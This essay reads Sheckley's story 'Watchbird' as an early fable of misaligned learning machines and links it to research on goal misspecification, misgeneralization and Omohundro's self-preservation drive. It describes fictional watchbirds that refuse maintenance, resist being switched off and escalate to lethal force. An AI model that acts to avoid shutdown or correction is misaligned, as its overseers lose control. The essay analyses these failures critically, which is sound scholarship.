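# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953) as an early fable of misaligned learning machines

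## Robert Sheckley and the story he published in 1953

"Watchbird" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Robert Sheckley (1928–2005) about flying machines that the United States government sends out to prevent murder. It first appeared in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*. The machines can learn, and they come to apply the word "murder" to far more than their makers meant. The story is an early fictional treatment of a problem that AI researchers now study, in which a machine does great harm by faithfully pursuing a goal that is not quite the one people had in mind.

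In Sheckley's "Watchbird," seven manufacturers hold government contracts to build watchbirds, machines that sense the brain waves and gland secretions of a person about to kill and knock them down with an electric shock. Some murderers give off no such signs, so every watchbird also has learning circuits that search for new definitions and signs of murder, and all watchbirds share what each one learns. One manufacturer, Gelsen, objects to the circuits but gives way. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then the watchbirds begin to protect cattle, a condemned man in the electric chair, fish, flies, one another, cars with their engines running and growing crops. A surgeon's patient dies on the table, and famine sets in. The government orders the manufacturers to release Hawks, armored machines that learn faster and hunt watchbirds. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there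 are other kinds of living things to kill.

### A satirist at Galaxy

In a 2004 essay printed in the reference entry *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, Sheckley recalled that he was x-raying jet engine parts for Wright Aeronautical in New Jersey when his union went on strike. He spent the weeks of the strike writing short stories as hard and as fast as he could, and over the following months they began to sell. The magazine *Imagination* bought the first one. Frederik Pohl, a science fiction writer who also worked as an agent, took him on and promised to sell every word of science fiction he wrote.

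Sheckley's first published story, "Final Examination" (May 1952), which opens the free collection of his *Short Fiction*, already has the manner of "Watchbird". The narrator, who sells dresses in Manhattan and admits to knowing nothing about science, reads a small newspaper item about astronomers losing stars, thinks it cute, and goes to work. Millions more stars go out and a voice tells everyone on Earth that judgment is five days off, but the narrator keeps opening the store. Sheckley barely explains how any of this could happen and concentrates on what a shopkeeper, a salesgirl and a stock boy do about it. "Watchbird" likewise keeps cutting away from the manufacturers to a policeman, a farmer with a balky horse or a driver who wants a nap.

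Sheckley sent most of what he wrote to *Galaxy*, whose editor, H. L. (Horace) Gold, paid the best rates in the field and asked to see everything first. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance calls the two a perfect match, since Gold wanted more urbane science fiction and Sheckley was perhaps the most aggressively urbane writer in the field at the time. Sheckley remembered finishing at least a story a week in his first two or three years. Most were very short, and for years he had trouble getting beyond 1,500 words. "Watchbird" is one of the longer early stories. Gerald Jonas's New York Times obituary, *Robert Sheckley, 77, Writer of Satirical Science Fiction, Is Dead* (2005), gives a lifetime total of around 400 stories and more than 15 novels. Nobody is sure of the figure, because editors made Sheckley use pseudonyms to keep his name from appearing twice in one issue.

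Critics mostly read these stories as satire. Jonas compared Sheckley to Ray Bradbury, who also cared about spaceships and time machines only so far as they served his purpose. But Bradbury, Jonas wrote, mourned our failure to live up to our dreams of the future, while Sheckley mocked the self-delusion that produces them. The manufacturers in "Watchbird" show that self-delusion when they stand straight and tall in a room full of cigar smoke because they believe they are about to save mankind. The critic John Clute, in The Independent's *Robert Sheckley* (2005), ranked him with Philip K. Dick, C. M. Kornbluth, Pohl and Kurt Vonnegut as the best satirists of the complacency of the Eisenhower years. In SF Encyclopedia's *Sheckley, Robert*, Clute is harder on the later books and finds a "corrosive pessimism" under the jokes of the early ones.

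However, the SFF Remembrance reviewer finds it difficult to tell what Sheckley is for, or even what he is really against, and thinks the satire can read as plain nihilism. This complaint partly applies to "Watchbird", whose one doubter never manages to say clearly what he is afraid of. It matters less if one reads the story for how its machines go wrong, because Sheckley describes that very precisely.

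By the 1960s he was writing novels, among them *The Status Civilization* (1960) and *Mindswap* (1966), and selling stories to *Playboy*. SF Encyclopedia lists him as fiction editor of *Omni* from January 1980 to September 1981. *Omni* was a popular-science monthly whose circulation at times passed one million. It ran only two or three stories an issue, but it paid science fiction's highest rates. In 1982 he was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he had mentioned in "Watchbird" when the engineer Macintyre cites "an M.I.T. calculator" as proof that a complicated machine need not be conscious.

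The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA) named him Author Emeritus in 2001, though its *Robert Sheckley* page lists the award under 2000. According to SF Encyclopedia's *SFWA Grand Master Award* entry, the association introduced the title in 1995, apparently for long-serving writers it did not consider worthy of its Grand Master award. Sheckley had not retired, and he published at least fifty new stories from about 1990 until his death. Clute wrote that some people thought the award condescending, though Sheckley did not seem to mind.

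### Print, radio and television

Gold published "Watchbird", with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller, in the February 1953 *Galaxy*. It was a strong issue that also included Theodore Sturgeon's "A Saucer of Loneliness", Damon Knight's "Four in One" and the last part of a Clifford D. Simak serial. Pohl reprinted "Watchbird" in his anthology *Shadow of Tomorrow* the same year. Author Wars' *Watchbird* also lists printings in Sheckley's own collection *Notions: Unlimited* (1960) and a 1967 paperback of *Untouched by Human Hands*.

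"Watchbird" is probably only in the British version of *Untouched by Human Hands*, Sheckley's first collection. According to SFF Remembrance, the story was collected there soon after its magazine appearance, but the American (1954) and British (1955) versions had different contents, and the only edition on the Author Wars list is from 1967 and priced in shillings. Pulphouse, a small press in Oregon, issued "Watchbird" as a separate small book in 1990, and it is also in the New York Review Books selection *Store of the Worlds* (2012).

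Anyone can now read "Watchbird" for free. American works of that period lost their copyright after 28 years unless someone renewed it. The volunteers who prepared the Project Gutenberg edition searched extensively, found no evidence of a renewal, and released the text in August 2009. Its catalogue page recently showed 1,316 downloads in thirty days.

The ABC radio series *Tales of Tomorrow* opened with a half-hour version of "Watchbird" on January 1, 1953, a month before the date on the magazine's cover. According to Tangent Online's *Watchbird* page, listeners had probably just read the story, since magazines reached newsstands ahead of their cover dates. The series ran only until April 9. The same page has a plot summary in which the year is 2003 and the military takes over a thought-reading device and mounts it on the watchbirds. None of this is in the magazine text, so it presumably comes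 from the broadcast. In the printed story, the watchbird detects only a brain wave and a glandular smell, and much of the later trouble comes from the gap between those signs and an actual intention to kill.

SFFaudio, a site that catalogs science fiction recordings, lists two more radio plays. Springbok Radio in South Africa broadcast one in 1968 in its series *SF'68*. William F. Nolan and Ytzhak Berle adapted the other, from 2000, for the American series *2000X*. Gregg Margarite also recorded a complete reading of about 47 minutes for the volunteer audiobook project LibriVox.

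The story was much harder to adapt for television. Sheckley sold it to *The Outer Limits*, an anthology series, while he was making working trips to Hollywood, and the producers hired him to write the script. He was writing it reasonably happily when the studio telephoned to ask what a watchbird looked like and how to show one on screen. Sheckley thought the story already answered the first question and that the second was the studio's problem. He asked to leave the project and went back to New York. The studio's questions were understandable, because Sheckley gives a watchbird an aluminum hide, stiff wings and a weight of about a pound, but few other physical details.

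A television version finally appeared two years after Sheckley's death. Sam Egan wrote it and Harold Becker directed it for *Masters of Science Fiction*, a series of six hour-long episodes with the physicist Stephen Hawking as its unseen host. In Egan's script, the watchbirds begin as unmanned military weapons and are then used by police in a few cities. In Sheckley's story, they come out of research into criminals, and the President sends them to every city and town in the country in a single decision. Egan's machines are therefore dangerous from the start, whereas Sheckley's have never had any purpose except to save lives. Using them in only a few cities also amounts to a trial, which Sheckley's government never thinks to hold. Egan's watchbird also has a voice, provided by the actress Sally Kellerman. Neither Gelsen nor Macintyre is in the cast list, though Sean Astin's character keeps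 Gelsen's first name, Charlie.

ABC broadcast four of the six episodes in August 2007 and, without giving a reason, dropped "Watchbird" and "Little Brother", Walter Mosley's story of a courtroom with no human judge or jury. The Canadian channel Space showed "Watchbird" on December 9, 2007, and a DVD of the whole series came out in August 2008. The Science Channel gave the episode its first American broadcast on February 12, 2012, when it reran the series under the title *Stephen Hawking's Sci-Fi Masters*.

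### Other machines that fail the people they serve

Sheckley wrote several other stories like "Watchbird" about devices that work and still let somebody down. In a survey of his short fiction for the magazine Strange Horizons, David Horwich groups "Watchbird" with "The Gun Without a Bang" under what he calls the Frankenstein theme, the hidden dangers and drawbacks of science and technology. He finds the same theme in a story with a much stranger robot.

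That story is "The Minimum Man". A planetary settlement board hires Anton Perceveral, a man with no talent, to live alone on an unexplored world, because if he can survive there, anyone can. The board sends a robot with him. As Perceveral slowly learns to look after himself, the robot seems to malfunction, and its accidents grow more destructive. He eventually discovers that the board's designers built it to sabotage him as he improved, presumably because an explorer who gets good at the job ruins the test. He takes on the dangerous task of deactivating the robot and succeeds, but this ends his career because he is now too competent to be an explorer.

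Perceveral's robot and the watchbirds both do what their circuits dictate, but the harm has a different source in each case. The robot wrecks Perceveral's camp because the board wanted it to, so it serves the board perfectly while it works against the man who has to live with it. In "Watchbird", the machines drive a surgeon away from his patient, which nobody from the President down to the engineers wanted.

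In "Bad Medicine", a psychotherapy machine meant for Martians treats a human being by mistake. The machine works properly, but its treatment is wrong for the patient. *Dimension of Miracles* (1968) has a smaller example, a city on an alternative Earth that "behaves like a Jewish mother", as the critic Malcolm Kiniry puts it.

SFF Remembrance notes that Sheckley had also used a similar ending in "The Leech". He published that story under a pseudonym in *Galaxy* in December 1952, two months before "Watchbird". In both stories, the characters find a quick solution to their problem, and the closing lines imply that the solution will cause a bigger one. The reviewer attributes the repetition to formula, which is a fair guess, since Sheckley was writing a story a week.

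AI researchers now have separate terms for several ideas that Sheckley's plots mix together. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, though, as in "The Minimum Man," the two may intend opposite things. A simple example of alignment is a robot vacuum cleaner that picks up dust but leaves a dropped earring alone. Goal misspecification means giving a machine a stated goal that differs from what its makers want, as when a company sets its automated phone line to keep calls short and the line starts cutting customers off. A proxy is a measurable sign that stands in for the thing one cares about. A smoke alarm uses smoke as a proxy for dangerous fires, so it also goes off when someone burns toast. Goal misgeneralization is the hardest of these to notice because the training signal was correct, but the system learned an unintended goal that also fit the training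 and pursues it in new situations. If an owner rewards a dog for coming when called, but always calls it from the kitchen, the dog may have learned to run to the kitchen, and the owner will not find out until she calls it from the garden.

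## How the watchbirds' definition of murder widens

When Gelsen admits that he knows only roughly what is inside a watchbird, his chief engineer, Macintyre, recites the five conditions that the makers built into its circuits:

1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence by a living organism, consisting of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism".
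3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without these changes.
5. Data that fit condition two can reveal those murderers as well.

The first three conditions govern the routine work, and the last two govern the learning circuits. Macintyre calls the arrangement foolproof, and Gelsen cannot find anything wrong with it.

The mistake is in condition two, which never mentions human beings. Any living organism can be the victim or the murderer. The condition also leaves out most of what people ordinarily consider before calling something murder, such as whether the killing was lawful or whether the act was meant to help. Butchers and surgeons both fit the definition. Even a farmer who whips a horse fits it, because "maltreating" is on the list and the horse does not have to die.

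### The signs that hide the mistake

Condition three comes from research on murderers, which linked certain brain waves and gland secretions to the moments just before a killing. The researchers built a machine to detect these signs, and smaller versions of it eventually went into the watchbirds. Since the research covered only people who murder other people, a slaughterhouse worker presumably gives off no such signs when he kills cattle. A watchbird that reacted only to the signs would not stop him, although his daily work counts as murder under condition two.

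The signs also miss some real murderers. The makers estimate that watchbirds without learning circuits, relying on the signs alone, would stop seventy percent of murders. These watchbirds would hardly ever bother anybody else. The learning circuits are meant to stop the other thirty percent, but condition five directs them to whatever fits condition two, which covers every cow, fish and blade of grass in the country.

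The table below follows five people from the story. Sheckley never shows a watchbird without learning circuits, so the third column is an inference from the first three conditions.

| Person | What the makers intended | What a machine using only the signs would do | What the learning machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinelli, a panicking thief about to shoot a grocer | Stop him | Stop him | Knocks him down with one shock |
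| Greco, a hired killer who feels nothing as he takes aim | Stop him | Miss him | Knocks him down twice, then kills him |
| A slaughterhouse worker | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Knocks him out |
| A surgeon making the first incision | Leave the surgeon alone | Leave the surgeon alone | Drives the surgeon away and stands guard while the patient dies |
| Jackson, a driver switching off his engine to take a nap | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Knocks him back from the ignition key twice |

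Greco's case is the only one in which learning helps, and there it does what the makers hoped. Gelsen had been frightened of the learning circuits, but cases like Greco's probably help explain why he is soon ready to admit he was wrong about the watchbirds. As long as the watchbirds mostly stop robbers and hired killers, a machine that protects people behaves just like one that protects living organisms, so Gelsen cannot tell from the excellent reports which of the two he has built.

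### From cattle to potatoes

The slaughterhouse worker is the first sign of trouble, and Gelsen takes it calmly. He tells the meat packers to mechanize their slaughtering and decides that the circuits need minor adjustments. His advice would have worked at first, because condition two requires the murderer to be a living organism and a mechanical slaughtering line is not one. It would have stopped working once the watchbirds began to count machines as alive.

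Next, a watchbird gets into a prison and knocks down the warden and two guards to save a man strapped into the electric chair. One guard shouts that this isn't murder. He is legally right, but the makers wrote no exception for state executions. Then the watchbirds protect a balky horse from Farmer Ollister's whip, a deer from a hunter and fish from fishermen, one of whom telephones Gelsen to complain that his family is starving. The watchbirds have made no factual error so far. Macintyre concedes that fish and animals are living organisms and adds, "We just don't think that killing them is murder."

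Washington now orders a temporary shutdown, but the definitions keep spreading. An old man stalks a fly with a rolled newspaper, and a watchbird gives him a mild shock to save the fly, which stops his weak heart. Meanwhile Monroe, the manufacturer on the Coast, has switched off about a quarter of its watchbirds. Gelsen infers that the rest put the data together and concluded that they must be living organisms too, since they carry on most of the same functions and no one has told them otherwise.

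Most of the stranger extensions depend on the watchbirds counting themselves as alive. A cow, a fish and a fly are alive in the ordinary biological sense, but once a watchbird counts as alive, other things can qualify by resembling one. A car is made of metal and it runs, so the watchbirds won't let Jackson turn off his engine. They also decide that the Earth is a living organism and stop farmers from plowing. Later they protect radios, because a radio has a voice and a red glow, and it grows cold when somebody switches it off.

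Grain and potatoes come up after the car and the Earth but before the radio, so the sequence doesn't run steadily from the sensible to the absurd. A potato is alive, and the watchbirds could have protected it in the first week on a plain reading of condition two. To protect the car, they also had to mistake it for a living thing.

Condition two also allows anything alive to be a murderer, so the watchbirds eventually police animals and plants. They kill wolves for attacking rabbits and rabbits for eating vegetables. They burn creepers that are strangling trees, and they execute a butterfly for "outraging a rose".

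### The network

The watchbirds share what they learn immediately, so a method that works against one hired killer becomes available in every city, and mistakes spread just as fast. Monroe switches off watchbirds in its own region, and soon afterward a watchbird in Gelsen's repair room knocks out the senior control engineer, who was trying to turn it off. Because the watchbirds share what they learn, Gelsen's could learn to resist without first losing any of their own.

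The engineers can't change all the watchbirds at once. There is no central control, and they can work on a watchbird only when it comes in for its weekly checkup. Macintyre thinks he can design a restricting circuit, but he would presumably have to install it in thousands of machines one by one, while any new definition spreads to all of them instantly. The watchbirds stop coming in for checkups before he can try.

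### Why a watchbird resists the off switch

Researchers' standard argument for why an intelligent machine might resist shutdown differs from the reason in the story. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteract this tendency. He illustrated this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It doesn't need to value its existence for its own sake, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, including chess.

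A watchbird protects itself because it has put itself, like a fly, in the class of things nobody may harm, not because it has calculated that it should. So Gelsen is right, in a way, when he protests that the machines "haven't got any sense of self-preservation."

A chess robot of the kind Omohundro describes would normally accept maintenance if it expected to come back in working order, because a worn-out robot plays bad chess. The watchbirds refuse maintenance. They have a built-in order to return to the factory, but watchbirds that return get switched off, which they now count as murder, and their order to prevent murder is stronger. So they stay in the air and wear out. Macintyre expects them to last six months to a year, but many of their delicate parts are out of line well before then.

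The two problems would also need different repairs. The makers could have fixed the one in the story by adding to condition two that watchbirds are not living organisms. That would not solve Omohundro's problem, because a watchbird able to plan ahead could still work out that it prevents no murders while it is switched off.

Omohundro also expects advanced systems to guard their goals against change, because a system whose goals change will stop working toward its current ones. The watchbirds have no such safeguard. Their purpose remains "to stop murder" throughout the story, but they keep revising what counts as murder, and nothing in the five conditions makes them check a revision against the original meaning.

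### Lethal shocks and starving cattle

The original directives allow a watchbird to kill a murderer if all other means fail. Greco dies under this rule early in the story, after two shocks fail to make him give up. Later the watchbirds apply the rule to everyone. They find that murder has increased enormously since they began work, conclude that mild shocks have failed, and start shocking to kill.

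Sheckley points out that the increase is real by the watchbirds' own count, because their new definitions have created so many more possible murders. Suppose murders of people fall from 100 a week to 25 while the watchbirds begin to count 10,000 swatted flies a week. Their weekly total rises from 100 to 10,025, even though people are much safer. The watchbirds compare a count made under the old definition with one made under the new definition and treat the difference as evidence about their methods. A human statistician would avoid this mistake by applying the same definition to both periods.

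People do not stay safer. By this time ordinary homicide has risen by fifty percent, and the police captain says there is more murder than ever. Officer Celtrics, back in Homicide, blames this on the watchbirds being "too busy guarding cars and slugging spiders". There are only thousands of them, so each new kind of victim leaves them less time for the people they were built to protect, a problem that stronger shocks cannot solve.

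The lethal shocks also seem inconsistent with the watchbirds' belief that they are alive. If a watchbird is alive, then when it kills a wolf, it is a living organism stopping the functions of another, which is murder under condition two. Sheckley never explains why the watchbirds don't stop one another. Perhaps the rule about killing murderers exempts them, which would mean the makers thought of an exception to their definition only for their own machines.

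While the watchbirds protect cattle from slaughter, cattle starve to death in their pens in Chicago because farmers in the Midwest can't cut hay. Sheckley explains that starvation is an act of omission and the watchbirds respond only to acts of commission. This follows from condition two, which defines murder as an act of violence. The surgeon's patient dies for the same reason, since the incision is an act and the illness is not. The narrator once calls the watchbird's strongest order the "preservation of life", which is too generous, because a machine trying to keep as many organisms alive as possible would have let the surgeon operate.

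Counting omissions as murder too would not have solved the problem. The watchbirds treat a blade of grass as equal to a President, and nothing can both feed the wolves and save the rabbits. Sheckley writes that no one had told the watchbirds that "all life depends on carefully balanced murders." A machine that had to prevent starvation as well as killing, for every organism equally, would have an impossible job and might interfere with people even more.

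### Misspecification or misgeneralization

Most of what goes wrong is goal misspecification, meaning that the makers wrote down a different goal from the one they had in mind. Macintyre works this out himself. He says everyone assumed that they wanted all murder stopped and that the watchbirds would think as people do, and that the makers should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. He overstates his case, since knowing what murder is does not prevent it. A short list of exceptions for food, surgery and the courts would have prevented much of the early trouble, but nobody would have thought to include car engines.

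*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes what designers want, the blueprint they build the system from, and how the system behaves. Misspecification is a gap between what the designers want and the blueprint, while misgeneralization is a gap between the blueprint and the behavior. When a watchbird attacks a slaughterhouse worker, a surgeon or a farmer harvesting potatoes, its behavior matches the blueprint, so the fault lies with the people who wrote condition two.

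The cars, the radios and the Earth are different, because nothing in condition two makes a car a living organism. Here the watchbirds' behavior departs from their design. These cases also meet another of the paper's requirements, that the system remain competent. The watchbird that guards Jackson's ignition key still flies and aims skillfully, but it does so to protect a car.

Even so, the modern term fits these cases only loosely, because Shah and colleagues use it for systems that learn from feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand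 end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. It had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but going right had earned exactly the same rewards. The program did much better when they placed the coin at random in just two percent of the training levels.

A watchbird has no reward signal. It reasons badly from an explicit definition, concluding that other machines can be alive because watchbirds are machines and are alive. The CoinRun program instead drew the wrong lesson from examples that could not have taught it the difference between the coin and the right-hand end of the level. That proxy leads the program away from the coin, whereas the watchbird's proxy, the brain wave, keeps it close to what its makers wanted until it learns to do without it.

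Another experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to the story because the program, like a watchbird, learns continuously, with no separate training period. It earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. At first it chops so badly that any improvement earns it more rewards. Once it chops well, it usually clears the whole forest and then earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave enough trees for the forest to recover. The watchbirds' early success also leads to ruin, but they lose nothing in a famine, so they lack the correction that the program gets when the forest disappears and its rewards fall.

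Learning without rewards does not always go this way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes a program that kept learning in the altered levels without any information about rewards and still generalized correctly to the coin. Sheckley's machines drift because of the definition they start from and the way they extend it, and a reader of condition two could have foreseen the attack on the slaughterhouse worker. Learned goals are harder to foresee because they are not written down. Researchers are still looking for ways to predict them from a system's training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs trained in more than 100 different ways and each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

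A harmless case from 2026 shows how a learned habit can spread in a commercial system. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models had begun putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 percent. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of all answers but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style, but the reward unintentionally favored answers with creatures in them.

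That part was misspecification. But OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same rate in answers without that personality. This resembles misgeneralization, although a verbal tic isn't really a goal. The company thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because some of the models' answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, went back into the training data. The watchbirds' definitions grow in a similar way, because all of them treat each conclusion as a fact and reason further from it.

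OpenAI could at least find the cause and remove it. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than the previous model, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit the mentions.

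## Why the machines are released, and why the remedy is another machine

Gelsen raises his objection too late to change anything. Sheckley opens the story with the seven manufacturers waiting for a government representative, who tells them that the President, with the consent of Congress, is setting up a watchbird division in every city and town. Each company will have a monopoly on supplying and servicing one region, and all will have top priority on strategic metals and manpower. The factories have been ready for months, and the president of Southern Consolidated promises a first batch within the week. The representative is closing the meeting when Gelsen asks whether they will manufacture the present model.

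*The Law-Giving Machines*, a 2013 review on the blog The Late Enlightenment, calls the story naive for saying little about the interests of the people behind the program. Sheckley mentions the monopolies and the contracts, but his manufacturers don't seem cynical. They believe they are saving the world, and they glare at Gelsen for delaying them.

### The seventy percent argument

The representative can use Gelsen's own testimony against him. Gelsen had said that the watchbird needed learning circuits to be completely efficient, because without them it would stop only an estimated seventy percent of murders. Now Gelsen can say only that there might be "a moral danger" in letting a machine make decisions that rightfully belong to people. One of the company presidents answers that the watchbird will merely reinforce the decisions honest men have always made. The representative is more sympathetic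 and finds it sad that a machine must enforce the law, but he knows no other way to stop murderers before they strike. He says that restricting the watchbird "on philosophical grounds" would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year.

This is a good argument for having watchbirds, but Gelsen objects only to the learning circuits. Suppose the country has 1,000 murders a year. By the makers' estimate, watchbirds without the circuits would prevent 700 of them, so the circuits could save at most another 300 people. The representative should have weighed those 300 lives against any new harm the circuits might do, which nobody at the meeting has tried to estimate. Instead, he talks as if removing the circuits would mean saving none of the 1,000. The government could have released the simpler model that week and tested the learning model in a small area.

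Gelsen doesn't suggest this, and his own argument is weak. He is "one hundred per cent in favor" of a machine to stop murder, so he already accepts that a machine may decide when to knock a man down. Even a watchbird without learning circuits would make that decision.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a better reason to worry in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised 1954). He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, so people must examine the rules it follows before they let it decide anything. A machine that can learn need not decide as they would have, or in ways they would accept. The watchbirds have both faults. *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a review on the University of Sydney blog Theory and Practice, blames the catastrophe on this mixture of learning and literal-mindedness.

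Using Wiener's point, Gelsen could have asked what the watchbirds would count as murder after a month of learning, which nobody knew. He could also have asked who would check a new definition before the watchbirds acted on it, and how quickly the makers could ground them all. Nobody would check the definition, and grounding the watchbirds would take at least a week.

### No more dangerous than a thermometer

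Gelsen takes his worry to Macintyre, who guesses that he is afraid the machines will wake up and decide to rule the world. Macintyre assures him that watchbirds are no more dangerous than a car, an IBM calculator or a thermometer, that they have no more consciousness or volition than those do, and that they only respond to stimuli.

Macintyre is right that the watchbirds are not conscious. Pullman (2020), in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, describes them as conscious, but Sheckley writes that they are not, and that they feel no accomplishment and no fear of failure. Macintyre is wrong, however, to think that this makes them safe. A car can kill people without being conscious. A thermometer is harmless because it only displays a number, which gives somebody a chance to notice an error before acting on it, whereas a watchbird acts on its own reading. The watchbird's learning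 circuits are also designed to change what it responds to, while a thermometer will respond to heat next year just as it does today.

Gelsen comes close to saying this when he points out that the watchbirds can act on what they learn and that no one is monitoring them. Macintyre replies with the speech about thermometers. When Gelsen asks specifically about the learning circuits, Macintyre explains why the watchbirds need them, which Gelsen already knows, but doesn't address whether the circuits are safe.

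Macintyre even thinks the watchbirds' inhumanity is the best thing about them, since nobody can bribe or drug one. But nobody can reason with one either. The driver Jackson correctly tells a watchbird that a car isn't alive and that he isn't trying to kill it, but this doesn't change what the watchbird does.

Macintyre has lived with watchbirds for six years and "had never found it necessary to have an attitude" about them. Wiener thought this was a common American failing. He wrote that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He gave the example of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but had no particular interest in the music, only in the mechanism.

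### The good news and the slaughterhouse

The early fall in violent crime persuades Gelsen that he was wrong about the watchbirds. Crime halves and then halves again, a total drop of 75 percent. That is barely more than the 70 percent cut in murder that the makers expected from watchbirds without learning circuits. The comparison is rough, because violent crime includes more than murder, but the drop is still weak evidence that the circuits were worth the risk.

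When Gelsen advises the meat packers to mechanize, he adds, "I never liked that business myself." The Late Enlightenment picks out this exchange because one man can suddenly force a whole industry he disapproves of to change, and he no longer seems reluctant. His dislike of slaughterhouses also makes it easier for him to treat a fault in his machine as somebody else's problem.

Gelsen then goes back to his paperwork, and Sheckley never shows him ordering the minor adjustments he thinks the circuits need. This is probably his best chance to fix the watchbirds, because they still come in every week and haven't yet learned to stay away.

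### Three ways to stop the watchbirds

The makers can switch off watchbirds only at their weekly checkups, so Washington's shutdown order would take a week to carry out even if every watchbird came in, and those still flying would keep learning in the meantime. If the makers had been able to stop all of them at once, none would have been left to conclude that switching off a watchbird is murder.

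Macintyre's restricting circuit, which would presumably limit what the watchbirds treat as murder, is a sensible idea, but he can't install it once they stop coming in. He says the watchbirds "just have to be told" that some things that look like murder are not. They constantly share information with one another, so one corrected watchbird might have passed the exceptions on to the rest. Strangely, nobody considers this, and Sheckley doesn't say whether it would work.

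At a second meeting with the government, Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds run down by themselves, which nearly starts a riot. By Macintyre's estimate, that could take a full year. Parts of the country already have famine, and waiting a year would mean losing at least one harvest. Gelsen knows the difficulty, because he was the one who asked Macintyre what people were going to eat in six months, but he has no plan for feeding anyone. Imported food might have helped, since the watchbirds seem to operate only in the United States, but nobody suggests it. The president of Monroe has a point when he complains that Gelsen is philosophizing while people die.

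The advantage of waiting is that the watchbirds will wear out within about a year, whatever they have learned. Gelsen warns that the cure will be worse than the disease, but he can't explain why, so he loses to much the same argument as before. At the first meeting, the representative said that caution would let people be murdered, and now the manufacturers and the government say that it will let people starve. This time the representative adds that refusing to carry out the plan will be treason.

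The plan to build the Hawks began with Macintyre thinking aloud about the rabbit plague in Australia, which people had ended with a germ that, as he remembers it, "attacked only rabbits." That limit made the germ a reasonable weapon, because a germ can't reason about what else might count as a rabbit. But the Hawks have learning circuits, and Macintyre is proud that they learn faster than the watchbirds.

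### The Hawks

The Hawks have no restricting circuits because the government wanted the watchbirds destroyed quickly. The engineers also ruled out remote control as too slow. That may be true, since a person steering by radio could easily lose a watchbird that dodges and takes cover. But a built-in limit on targets, or a timer that switched a Hawk off after a month, would only have taken longer to design, without slowing the Hawk in the air. The representative wanted the assembly lines running within the week.

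In *Droning On*, the novelist Alan Dean Foster (2022) describes a real device that could end up working without its human operator in a similar way. Axon, which makes Tasers, had proposed putting one on a small drone that a person would steer by watching a screen. Foster thinks that if a suspect were out of the operator's range, it would be comparatively simple to give the drone a description and send it to find and disable the person by itself. He doesn't believe Axon was considering this, but he tells his readers to read "Watchbird".

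Macintyre reports that the Hawks shot down seventy-two watchbirds one day and fifty the next. He expects the number to rise again, though he admits that the watchbirds are learning to take cover and that the others learn something from each one that falls. Two days are too few to show a trend, but fifty a day is slow against the thousands of watchbirds Sheckley describes. If there are 10,000, destroying them at that rate would take 200 days, and some would be wearing out by then anyway. If the daily number kept falling in the same proportion, the Hawks would destroy only about 235 in all, including those two days. To do better, they have to learn faster than the watchbirds, and that ability makes the Hawks dangerous. Pullman says the Hawks kill most of the watchbirds before turning on people, but Sheckley ends the story long before they could have killed that many.

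Gelsen finally asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone. He suggests that Macintyre design something to hunt the Hawks, just in case, and points out that it will have to be even more self-sufficient. "We can dope something out," Macintyre says, much as he did about the restricting circuit.

In the last lines, a Hawk that has been hunting living organisms "metallic like itself" discovers that there are other kinds. Its definition of a living organism widens from machines to everything else alive, whereas the watchbirds started with living things and came to include machines. This is worse because a wider definition gives the Hawk more things to kill, while it gave the watchbirds more things to protect, which harmed people in the process. The Late Enlightenment compares the ending to a proposal for building AIs to fight other AIs, which could go wrong like an autoimmune disease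 if the definition of an AI came to include human beings.

Sheckley doesn't show a Hawk attacking a person, but he gives no sign of anything that would prevent it. The watchbirds would presumably try to stop one, since they still protect every living thing, but the Hawks are shooting them down.

### The missing off switch

Some readers find this hard to believe. In the 2013 comments on Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953*, one person grouped "Watchbird" with the many stories since *Frankenstein* in which inventors create an incredible technology but can't or don't bother to build in a kill switch. Another objected to drones with no off switches and to a testing cycle that "never passes the laugh test."

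The watchbirds have an off switch, but it doesn't work from a distance. Sheckley explains the lack of a remote switch only for the Hawks. The lack is harder to accept in the watchbirds, because they already send messages to one another across the country, and an order to land could presumably have been sent the same way. Perhaps the makers feared that a murderer would learn to send it, but nobody in the story says so.

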